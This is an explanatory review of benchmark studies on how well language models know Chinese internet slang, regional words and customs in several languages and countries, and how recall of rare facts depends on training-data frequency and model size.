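ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 almost always picks the right meaning from a list, but it fully reconstructs only 41% of the texts. DeepSeek-V3.2's small lead in translation is somewhat suspect because the model was also the judge. Its scores agreed closely with people's on a sample of 150 texts, but a slight preference for its own wording could produce a lead of this size.

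Hardly any model can identify the kind of wordplay in a text. Lin and colleagues speculate that earlier research is partly responsible, because it focused on detecting abuse in disguised Chinese and paid little attention to how the disguises work. The prompt may also matter, since it described the three kinds of wordplay only briefly.

In a small human comparison, three participants who knew Chouxiang culture answered 95% of the dialogue questions correctly, and two who did not know it answered 64% correctly. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly below the second group, and Qwen3-Max scored slightly above it. All five participants could presumably read ordinary Chinese. The human scores in *CNeo-Bench* also come from people who follow internet slang, and many other native speakers would score lower.

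### Explaining the expressions in English

Of the five tests, *CIBuzzBench* (September 2026) covers the newest models. Wang and colleagues gathered 3,001 buzzwords, mostly from public meme encyclopedias, and asked six models to explain each one in English. A judge model scored every explanation from 0 to 5, and people scored a sample. The models also had to choose the best English equivalent from four options.

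| Model (September 2026) | Explanation, judge's score | Explanation, people's score | Judge's score with instructions in Chinese | Choice of equivalent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.12 | 4.10 | 4.04 | 88 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.94 | 3.50 | 3.95 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.69 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.57 | 3.11 | 3.46 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.36 | 80 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.98 | 3.02 | 3.72 | 82 |

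On this scale, 3 means a partly correct explanation and 4 a mostly correct one. The models usually get the topic and mood of a buzzword right but miss a narrower part of its meaning. "Yue Lao has resigned" refers to the Chinese god of marriage, and people post it to say that money now matters more to them than romance. GLM-5.2 explained it as meaning that the speaker was doomed to stay single. All six models chose "cupid quit" as its equivalent, while the expected answer was "money over love".

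A model could explain an expression correctly and still fail to use that knowledge. Read aloud in Chinese, "4000+" is *si qian jia*, which sounds close to *si quan jia*, a curse that wishes death on someone's whole family. GPT-5.5 explained this correctly, but then chose "four thousand plus" as the English equivalent and labelled the expression harmless. Across the set, models were much worse at identifying harmful buzzwords than harmless ones. This matters for moderation because people use such disguises to get past filters.

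The scores depend on more than whether a model knows the buzzwords. GLM-5.2 gained 0.74 points when the instructions were in Chinese, although the buzzwords were the same and the answers still had to be in English. Wang and colleagues also added two solved examples, using other buzzwords, to GPT-5.5's prompt for a subset of the test. The average human rating rose from 3.13 to 4.02, while the judge's score stayed at about 3.7. Two examples cannot teach a model hundreds of other words, but they probably showed GPT-5.5 how specific an explanation should be. If so, its lower rating without them was partly due to how it wrote its answers.

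GPT-5.5 had also drafted the reference explanations, which people then checked and corrected. This could have favoured it, yet it came third.

### Which expressions are hardest

The studies seem to disagree about which expressions are hardest. In *CIBuzzBench*, models scored lowest when explaining sound puns (3.32 on average) and metaphor, irony and similar devices (3.34), and highest on widely used slang (4.19). Xie and colleagues list quotations, sound puns and abbreviations as the hardest. But in *CNeo-Bench*, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on sound-alike characters than on the test as a whole, and did worst on foreign borrowings.

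The results conflict much less when models are compared with people. In *CNeo-Bench*, Kimi-K2.5 falls furthest below the human score on sound-alike characters, by 23 points. DeepSeek-V3 also trails people most on sound puns in CHIME's multiple-choice test, scoring 71% to their 88%. Mandarin speakers can say the characters to themselves and hear the joke, but a language model has to learn which characters sound alike from written text alone.

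People find quotations hard too, since anyone who hasn't seen the video a quotation comes from has few clues to its meaning. Quotations produced the lowest human scores in both *CNeo-Bench* (78%) and CHIME (83%), and the best models trailed people by only 10 and 3 points. The foreign borrowings in *CNeo-Bench* are easier than their scores suggest, because the judge sometimes rejected definitions that gave the right meaning but not the source language. People lost points this way too, for example by explaining *hajimi* as "cat" without mentioning Japanese.

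Most models in *CNeo-Bench* had less trouble with abbreviations made from English initials than with those made from pinyin initials. If a study puts both in one category, its result will depend on the proportion of each.

The results for wordplay based on shape conflict more directly. Lin and colleagues found visual disguises the hardest to decipher, but split characters were Kimi-K2.5's best category in *CNeo-Bench*. However, users have settled on a limited set of split characters, each with one correct solution, while an emoji used for its appearance can have many readings. GPT-5.1 scored 22% on split characters, so a strong model can lack even the easier skill.

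### Which models lead

Chinese models came first in CHIME, Mouse and *CNeo-Bench*, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in *CIBuzzBench*. These results may be consistent, because none of the other tests included a Gemini model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GPT-5.1 by four points in *CNeo-Bench*, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *CIBuzzBench*. *CIBuzzBench* tested newer versions, and GPT-5.5 may be better at explaining a buzzword in English than at defining it in Chinese. The evidence suggests that the best Chinese models are better than OpenAI's at defining expressions in Chinese, but it doesn't show that they are better than every foreign model.

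Progress between versions is also uneven. In *CNeo-Bench*, Kimi-K2.5 scored 6 points more than its predecessor Kimi-K2, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained only 1.5 points over DeepSeek-V3.

虎嗅网's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a drawing game played by models released later in 2026. Testers had nine models draw 150 words and phrases and guess what the others had drawn. GPT-6 Astra narrowly won with 75.5 points, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1. One of the phrases was "special forces tourism", a recent expression for trips that cram as many sights as possible into a day or two. The models drew soldiers in camouflage. They may not have known the expression, or they may have known it and drawn the part that was easiest to recognise. Asking the same models to define the phrase would show which.

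## How well do models know the words and customs of a single region?

Most Chinese internet expressions circulate nationwide because people see them on the same few platforms. Regional words reach fewer readers, and a model also has to know who uses them, as with the Spanish words *coche* and *carro* for "car". Customs pose the same problem, since gifts for new parents or dinner times can differ between regions that share a language.

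### Which word belongs to which country

VARILEX, a database of Spanish vocabulary, lists 9,057 words for 934 things in 21 countries, counting Puerto Rico. Local linguists marked each word as predominant or marginal in their country. Kawasaki turned these marks into 10,164 yes-no questions and 16,637 multiple-choice questions in which a model selects all the words that people in a country mainly use. The ten models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and seven open-weight models. None was among the strongest of 2026.

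Eight of the ten models did best on Spain in the yes-no test, and nine did in the choice test. The table gives averages over all ten models for seven of the countries, along with two features Kawasaki used to try to explain the differences. One is the amount of text in CEREAL, a collection of Spanish-language web pages sorted by country, in billions of tokens (words or parts of words). The other is lexical distance, which is 0 when a country mainly uses the same words as Spain and 1 when it shares none of them.

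| Country | Web text (billion tokens) | Distance from Spain | Yes-no test | Choice test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 48.8 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Argentina | 12.8 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Mexico | 10.8 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Chile | 6.6 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Colombia | 4.9 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Costa Rica | 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The choice column shows the chance-adjusted overlap score. The yes-no column shows F1, a standard measure that combines two shares:

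F1 = 2ph / (p + h)

Here *p* is the share of a model's yes answers that are right, and *h* is the share of a country's words to which the model says yes. The right answer to half of the questions is yes, so a model that always said yes would have p = 0.5 and h = 1, and would score 0.67. Only GPT-4o (0.69) and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite (0.70) scored higher overall. Ministral 3 8B scored 0.66, with little change from country to country, mostly because it said yes to nearly everything.

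Equatorial Guinea came last on the yes-no test but third on the choice test. Its last place is mainly due to weak models. Four of the ten scored 0.03 or less there because they almost never answered yes for a word that people in the country use. GPT-4o scored 0.72 for the country, its seventh-best result among the 21 countries.

Kawasaki fitted a regression for each model and each format, with the amount of text and the distance from Spain as predictors. The amount of text was usually the stronger predictor of yes-no scores, and distance was the stronger predictor of choice scores. Kawasaki suggests that a yes-no question shows one word on its own, so exposure to that word in texts from the country helps, while a list of options lets a model fall back on the words of Spain, which works well where people share them. Equatorial Guinea fits both parts of this explanation, because CEREAL has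 about 2,400 times as much text from Spain as from Equatorial Guinea, but only Cuba's vocabulary is closer to Spain's. Kawasaki also points out that a model could do well on the Equatoguinean choice questions without any specific knowledge of the country.

The regressions provide limited evidence because they include only 21 countries. One of these is Spain, which has a distance of zero and the highest scores, so it may account for much of the association with distance. On the yes-no test, the two predictors explained far more of the variation for weak models than for strong ones.

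Chile's results are harder to explain, because it came last on the choice test for every model despite having the fourth-largest amount of text. Kawasaki points to its distinctive vocabulary, but the vocabularies of Colombia and Costa Rica differ more from Spain's, and both countries scored much higher. The Chilean scores are also oddly uniform, from 0.125 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.152 for GPT-4o, whereas GPT-4o led Qwen2.5 7B by at least 0.09 in every other country. Chile is also the only country where GPT-4o did worse than Llama 3.1 8B on the yes-no test.

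If models simply lacked Chilean vocabulary, the better ones should still have kept some of their lead. A problem with the database's annotations for Chile would explain the pattern more easily, and Kawasaki mentions flawed annotations as a possible influence on the differences between countries.

An earlier and much smaller test also casts doubt on the Chilean result. In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 20 grammar questions and 10 vocabulary questions for each of seven dialect areas. Every model did best on the Spanish of Spain, where GPT-4o answered 29 of the 30 questions correctly. GPT-4o missed only one of the ten vocabulary questions for Chile, but three for the Andes and three for Mexico and Central America. Ten questions with few options are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that Chilean words are uniquely hard.

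### Recognising a local word and producing it

Dilsiz and colleagues presented *Far Out*, a study of 313 Australian English and 64 Indian English slang phrases, at a workshop in March 2026. They took the phrases from Wiktionary and Urban Dictionary, and one native speaker of each variety removed wrong or irrelevant entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four short scenes for each phrase.

Models chose the right phrase from four options 54% of the time for Indian English and 44% for Australian English. Qwen3-4B did best, with 80% and 59% on the generated scenes. Dilsiz and colleagues suggest that the models' training text may contain more Indian than Australian usage, or resemble Indian usage more closely. The gap could also arise because the Indian list is short and the phrases one reviewer kept may be easier to guess.

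Without the options, models almost never produced the phrase, and stating in the prompt that the answer was Australian or Indian slang helped little. No model exceeded 13% in any condition. Native speakers reviewed 120 poor answers from the best model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, and these answers fall into five types.

| Type of error | Expected phrase | Model's answer | Number of 120 |
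|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the plain word for the thing | maggot bag (a meat pie) | pie | 13 |
| Keeps the tone but loses the regional word | absolute unit (a very large person) | behemoth | 22 |
| Stays on the topic but changes the meaning | bogan (an unsophisticated working-class person) | heavy metal band | 20 |
| Misreads the situation | a kangaroo loose in the top paddock (not very bright) | more to this picture | 27 |
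| Makes no sense | amber fluid (beer) | 34 | 38 |

Dilsiz and colleagues conclude that models mostly understand the meaning but fail to find the regional form. Their counts only partly support this. The model kept the meaning or at least the topic in 55 of the answers, but nonsense was the most common single type. Half of the nonsense answers came from Australian web examples, whose sentences are short and untidy. The sample contains only the answers least similar to the expected phrase, so it overstates how often the model went completely wrong.

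A city dialect is a more extreme case. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) digitised a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. People elsewhere in the country know the dialect mainly from televised carnival speeches. The digital version pairs 2,351 words with definitions in Standard German. The team used 500 of the words to develop its methods and tested twelve open-weight models on the rest.

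The models defined 4.24% of the dialect words correctly on average, and the best, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 6.27%. When given a definition and asked for the dialect word, they were right 0.56% of the time on average. They correctly defined 87% of a sample of English dictionary words and supplied the right English word for a definition 59% of the time. Extra training on German did not help much, as Leo-HessianAI 70B, which specialises in the language, defined 4.81% of the dialect words.

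Some of the words can mislead even a reader who recognises the dialect's sounds. *Aaweiderworschd* corresponds to *Arbeiterwurst*, "worker's sausage", but means a pickled cucumber. Sound rules only help with words that have a Standard German counterpart, and *Schimmes*, "hunger", has no obvious one. Such words may be why extra help achieved so little. When Bui and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B with 50 dialect words and their definitions, chosen for spellings similar to the test word, its score rose to 9.24%. With spelling and sound rules that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had derived from 250 word pairs, Llama scored 8.37%.

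The models scored so low that no flaw in the test could reverse the result, but the comparison with English exaggerates the gap. A Standard German dictionary would have been a better control. The Mainz words also come from a sixty-year-old book, and the dialect has lost vocabulary since, so many people in Mainz today might not know them all, though nobody tested residents. The scores for supplying a word are even lower because only one exact spelling counted, although even the dialect's name has two spellings, *Meenzerisch* and *Määnzerisch*. In Mainz University's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence struggles to understand the Mainz dialect* (2026), the researchers say a likely cause is that people mostly speak the dialect and seldom write it.

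### Customs that differ within a country

Researchers who test knowledge of customs often treat a whole country as one culture. In *Common to Whom?* (January 2026), Madhusudan, More and colleagues checked that assumption for India by putting 611 questions about daily life to 25 people, five each from the north, south, east, west and centre. They accepted an answer for a region when at least four of its five participants agreed, which left 515 questions with 1,630 regional answers.

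All five regions had an accepted answer for 132 of the questions, but the answer was the same in every region for only 52 of them (39%). The most common gift for new parents, for instance, is jewellery in the north, bangles in the south and clothes in the east and west. Shops discount most at Diwali in the north but at Durga Puja in the east. Five people recruited online can't represent a region of several hundred million, and "the south" contains several states with different languages. Finer divisions would probably show even less agreement.

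Madhusudan and colleagues then asked eight models the same questions with the region named, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which also served as the judge. Their overall scores ran from 49.5% to 52.6%, but these include half a point for each partly correct answer. The models gave fully correct answers only 13.4% to 20.9% of the time, and partly correct ones 61% to 75% of the time.

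Madhusudan and colleagues examined 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 contained too much information. For example, when asked which colours people in western India avoid, the model should have answered black on auspicious holidays, but it also mentioned the new moon, periods of mourning and particular weekdays. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models elaborate on a generic picture of Indian culture and lack knowledge of the region.

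The team may be right that the models' knowledge is shallow everywhere, but a chatbot's habit of writing long answers would produce the same errors, and the extra details may be true. The team also takes the scores for the five regions, which are within about five points of each other, as evidence of shallow knowledge. A more direct test would be to measure how often a model's answer changes when the region in the question changes.

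In a second test, the models answered 79 multiple-choice questions about India with no region named. Each option was the usual answer in one or more regions. A model with no regional preference would pick each region's answer about 20% of the time. All eight models favored the central Indian answer (25% to 29%) and the northern one (22% to 26%), at the expense of the west and east. Equal shares are a debatable standard, since someone asked about "India" might sensibly describe what most Indians do. Still, users in Gujarat or West Bengal will more often get a default answer that reflects another region's custom.

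For BLEnD, a 2024 dataset, native speakers wrote and answered questions about food, work, school, family and holidays, such as when people usually eat dinner. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a competition with systems from 62 teams, extended it to 33 pairs of a language and a place, making it the widest survey of everyday customs. Because a few entries scored 100% for China, the organisers suspected that some newer models had been trained on the 2024 data, so they reported results mainly for the newly added places.

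The organisers ran GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt as a baseline, and it tied with the best team on short answers, both averaging 59.5%. It scored 85% for Singapore in English and 79% for France in French, but 39% for Sri Lanka in Tamil and 31% for Morocco in Arabic. On the multiple-choice test, it averaged 93% across 14 places, compared with 59% for short answers in the local languages of the same places.

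Guessing explains almost none of this gap, since correcting for it lowers the 93% only to about 90%. The wrong options probably explain more, because they are customs from other countries. A model that can tell a Swedish habit from a Moroccan one can often rule out all three. For Ecuador, GPT-4.1 picked the right custom 99% of the time but named it without options only 53% of the time.

The short-answer scores are too low because an answer counted only if its wording matched one that the native speakers had given, apart from small differences in grammar. One team had people re-mark its answers for Iran, and its score rose by 18 points. The organisers kept this rule because answers with similar meanings can be wrong. For example, "bread" and "a croissant" are different breakfasts.

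### Fluent explanations of Igbo culture

Asking a model to explain a custom or proverb is a stricter test than asking it for a name or a time. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, wrote 296 questions about Igbo life with the help of linguists and native speakers. About 30 million people speak Igbo, mostly in southern Nigeria. One question asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. Another asks what lesson is taught by the proverb that a child hangs his bag at the height his hand can reach.

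The team asked eight models each question twice, once with four options and once with a request for an explanation of two to four sentences. An Igbo linguist marked the explanations for a sample of 59 questions. On those questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 26.0% of the time. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 87.0% and 2.3%. None of the other models gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time.

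The choice test was too easy, at least with English prompts, where two open-weight models scored 99% or more. Many of the wrong options describe Western or generally African attitudes, and some are easy to reject without knowing anything about the Igbo. For example, one proverb says that the extended family shares resources before the nuclear family does. A wrong option says it demands strictly equal individual portions regardless of family hierarchy, which few proverbs anywhere would recommend.

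The linguist marked language and content separately, each from 0 to 2. Four of the models averaged between 1.74 and 2.00 for the quality of their language but only 0.06 to 0.10 for accuracy, because they wrote fluently about invented rituals and meanings. Weak Igbo can't be the main reason for the errors, since 93% of all the explanations were mainly fabrication with English prompts alone. Switching to Igbo made no reliable difference to accuracy for six of the eight models, whose scores were already close to zero, but it did worsen the language of several models. Llama 3 8B Lite fell from an average of 3.0 points out of 8 with English prompts to 0.1 with prompts entirely in Igbo, often because it repeated itself or broke off. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model whose accuracy improved in Igbo.

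These figures depend on one linguist's marks, and all eight models were much weaker than the best models available in October 2026, when the study appeared. The linguist gave every answer the same mark for accuracy and cultural richness, so the second scale adds no information. But one marker's judgement could hardly explain the difference between 26% and 97%, and the gap between choosing and explaining appears in all the models that answered normally.

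Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other seven models' explanations. Its grades for language quality agreed closely with the linguist's, but its grades for accuracy hardly agreed at all and were much too high. A model that doesn't know a little-known culture can evidently accept fluent but false explanations of it.

### Weak language or missing knowledge?

If a model answers a question in Igbo or Tamil incorrectly, it may have misunderstood the question, or it may not know the fact. In November 2026, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues built a test to tell these causes apart (*INCLUDE-2.0*). It has more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly from school, university and professional exams. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English.

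GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four groups by the kind of knowledge they require. *Region-agnostic* questions, on subjects such as mathematics or physics, have the same answer everywhere. *Region-conditional* questions, such as those on speed limits or the voting age, have answers that vary by country. *Region-anchored* questions concern widely documented facts about a particular place, such as major historical events. *Region-embedded* questions concern local matters that English sources hardly cover, such as traditional instruments, village cooking or minor historical figures. People who sorted a sample by the same definitions agreed with GPT-5.5 about 80% of the time.

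| Accuracy in the original language (%, November 2026) | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81 | 78 | 86 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 76 | 86 | 73 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77 | 76 | 83 | 67 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72 | 65 | 79 | 63 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71 | 67 | 80 | 57 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 37 | 38 | 30 | 35 |

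All the models did worse on embedded than on anchored questions, by an average of 14.5 points for the first four models in the table. Some of this drop may come from how the facts were sorted. GPT-5.5 classified which facts are poorly documented, and it may have labeled some that way partly because they were missing from its own knowledge.

The region-agnostic questions show how well a model handles the language itself, since a law of physics is the same in Yoruba and in English. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on them in the original languages and 76% in English translation, so it can handle the languages, and its lower score on embedded questions must come mostly from gaps in its regional knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38% in the original languages and 54% in English, a 16-point difference that regional knowledge doesn't explain. On embedded questions it scored 30% in the original languages and 35%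 in English, where guessing would give 25%, so it is weak in both the languages and regional knowledge.

Romanou and colleagues make the same separation for individual questions. For each model, they count how often it gets a question right in English and wrong in the original language. Let D(regional) be that share among the anchored and embedded questions, and D(agnostic) the share among the region-agnostic ones. The difference

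Δ = D(regional) − D(agnostic)

estimates how much of the loss is specific to regional facts, because general trouble with the language should affect both groups equally. D(regional) ran from 9% to 58% across the models, but Δ was never more than 5.8 points. Most of what models lose when they leave English is therefore a matter of language. Larger open-weight models were more accurate overall, but the researchers found no reliable sign that size narrows the gap between English and the original languages.

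Romanou and colleagues call a regional question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group did no better than chance on it in either the original language or English. These made up 13.6% of the regional questions. The share exceeded 30% in a few countries, and among countries with many questions it was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. Missing knowledge is the likely explanation, but a wrong answer key would produce the same result, and nobody checked all the translations. The frontier models did better on regional questions in the original language than in English, which suggests that they have some knowledge they cannot easily retrieve in another language.

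The model with the best average also isn't always the best in a given language. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first overall and in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model beat it in the other 36, but the difference was large enough to rule out chance in only eight of those.

### Comparing scores across the tests

Llama 3.3 70B took three of these tests. It correctly defined 6% of the old dictionary words from Mainz. It gave fully correct answers to 18% of the Indian questions, but the judge penalised extra detail. It chose the right option for 99% of the Igbo questions in English, but the wrong options were easy to eliminate, and it could explain almost none of the Igbo material. These scores therefore do not mean that it knows Igbo culture better than Indian customs.

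The most reliable comparisons keep the questions and the model the same and change one thing. For example, Uzor and colleagues asked for a choice and then for an explanation, and Romanou and colleagues put the same exam question in two languages. Comparisons between places are weaker, even within one test, because each place has its own questions and answer key. A hard exam in one country or careless marking in another can look like a gap in a model's knowledge, as may have happened with Chile.

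Most of the tests also lack a human score, so nobody knows how many of the Mainz words a resident would recognise, or how closely an ordinary Chilean would agree with the linguists who marked the Chilean list. The native speakers in the Indian study agreed with their region's answer at least four times in five, but only because Madhusudan and colleagues discarded the questions on which the speakers disagreed.

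The studies also tested models of different strength. INCLUDE-2.0 covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the Indian study covers GPT-5.2. Kawasaki's strongest models were GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Dilsiz and colleagues used nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, and Bui and colleagues tested only open-weight models. The very low scores for regional words therefore come from weaker models than the better scores for regional facts, and part of the difference may disappear once researchers give the vocabulary tests to the strongest models of late 2026.

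## How does recall depend on how often something appears in the training text?

The results so far suggest that models do best on whatever appears most often in their training text. Those tests could not confirm this directly, because most developers keep their corpora private. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used some of the few public corpora to count how many documents relate to a given fact, then checked whether models trained on that text could recall it. They used trivia questions because a program can find a poet's birthplace in a corpus far more easily than the meaning of a slang word.

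### Counting the documents behind an answer

For a question about the city where Dante was born, Kandpal and colleagues call a document relevant if it mentions both Dante and the answer, Florence. To find such documents, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to database entries, over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

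The counts are rough because a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. The team read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained some useful information. A count of 100 therefore means that about 33 documents contain the answer.

BLOOM-176B, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its training text and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy rose by an average of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, five times as many documents would add about seven points, and twice as many would add about three.

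Kandpal and colleagues therefore expect moderately larger corpora to help little. They also doubt that more varied sources would help much, because a fact that is rare in one of their five corpora is usually rare in the others. The rank correlation of the counts was at least 0.87 between any two corpora, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. But these corpora are mainly English and the questions are general trivia, so this pattern may not hold for a collection of Chilean forum posts.

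Predicting accuracy on rare facts requires counting the documents that mention the question's subject and its answer together. Counting all the documents that mention Dante, or all those that mention Florence, also predicted accuracy across the whole set of questions. But neither count predicted accuracy on questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that a model can be trained on many documents about Florence without learning who came from there.

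### Removing the documents

Questions about rare facts might also be harder to word clearly, which could explain the models' lower accuracy instead of frequency. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with people, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Those people had the background text in front of them, so the result rules out little beyond badly worded questions.

The stronger evidence comes from training the same kind of model twice. The team first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of English pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained again on the rest.

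The retrained model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. On questions with few, the two models hardly differed, because the original had answered few of those correctly. The retrained model also went through 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but that effect seems too small to explain the large drop. The experiment shows that a model tends to lose the answer to a well-covered question when all the relevant documents are removed. The only evidence for how much the tenth or the hundredth document adds is the correlation.

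### How large would a model have to be?

Larger models recall more at every frequency. Even on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters, so a small model can miss facts that appear very often in its training text.

Kandpal and colleagues examined how model size affects recall of rare facts by plotting accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of the number of parameters. The results for the BLOOM models fell very close to a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit). If this trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match the accuracy of people or of a strong question-answering system. Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure as 10¹⁵, which is a thousand times smaller.

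The target was high because the people it was based on could read the relevant passage, and the extrapolation is unreliable because it extends so far beyond the models used to fit it. The estimate supports the more modest conclusion that making models a few times larger would not have been enough.

### Size and frequency in one formula

In *Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues combined the two influences in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. OpenAlex, a public index of research, lists about 1.2 million works on the most common topic, climate change, and 32 on the rarest, preventing school dropout in rural areas.

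An automatic checker compared each reference's title, authors, year and other details with public databases. Another model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1. Four people rated a sample, and the checker's results matched their ratings 94% of the time. The checker never accepted an invented reference.

For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues fitted

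quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

P is the number of parameters (in billions, for the fitted values to make sense), and S is the number of works on the topic, which stands in for its frequency in the training text. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fitted values are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, which give these predictions:

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
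|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Because α is about 3.2 times β, a model with ten times the parameters does as well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many works. This probably understates the importance of frequency, because a thousand extra papers on a topic mostly add new references to remember rather than repeat old ones. Kandpal and colleagues counted repetitions of a particular fact, which is closer to the question here.

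The formula explains about 60% of the variation between combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.599). Model size alone explains 42.1%, and topic frequency adds 17.8%. Much of the rest depends on how developers trained each model, since two models of the same size could differ in quality by up to 0.23.

Smith and colleagues divide the S-shaped curve into three regimes. On the *floor*, models fill in a template. For example, eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. On the *ramp*, quality rises steadily with model size and frequency, and models often recall a real paper with some wrong details. Near the *ceiling*, further gains are small.

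The same model can perform much better on some topics than on others. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Larger models also recall less-cited papers. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 8B cited, the median had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

The team proposes that a model has to store far more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. The data are consistent with this account, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

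Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic. The rounded values above give about 33 trillion, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. It is still around 20,000 times smaller than the 10¹⁸ parameters that Kandpal and colleagues estimated. The two teams used different tests and targets, and both extrapolated well past the largest model they tested.

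All the references were in English, and the team had no access to any model's training text. Bibliographies also repeat a reference in nearly the same form each time, whereas slang and customs rarely appear in such a fixed form. Smith and colleagues warn against treating the fitted values as universal constants.

### Do newer models of the same size know more?

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found no sign that recent small models recall more rare facts than earlier ones, even though developers have greatly improved what small models can do. The test, first published in April 2026, has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as the founding year of a museum or the specialism of a little-known computer scientist. In Li's fit to the results of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters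 added about 16 points (R² = 0.910).

Li's fit is closer than that of Smith and colleagues partly because Li averaged over all the questions for each model. When Smith and colleagues averaged in a similar way, their R² rose to 0.794. Li also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions as ambiguous because a smaller reference model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not, but this also removed evidence against the trend. The slope is therefore more trustworthy than the very high R².

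Li then added release dates to the analysis. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual accuracy had improved as fast as performance on reasoning tests, it would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li's explanation is that a model can learn a general method for solving equations but has to store each founding year separately.

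A refusal counts as a wrong answer in this test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, a drop Li attributes mostly to more frequent refusals.

Model size has a similar effect on scores for Chinese slang. The Qwen3 models' scores in *CNeo-Bench* work out to about 13 more points for a tenfold increase in parameters. At least within a model family, recall of rare expressions seems to depend on size in much the same way as recall of rare facts.

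### Frequency in twelve languages

Li and Smith both had to estimate frequency from outside sources. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, could count it directly because the developers of OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, published its training corpus. The researchers asked OLMo for 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in each of 12 languages. For each fact and language, they counted the documents that contained both names, such as "France" and "Paris", in that language's spelling.

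The logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall had a correlation of 0.93 across all the languages. Recall of individual facts was less predictable. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency threshold that best separated the facts OLMo recalled from those it missed. This threshold classified facts correctly 82% of the time in English, 75% in Chinese and 60% in Spanish.

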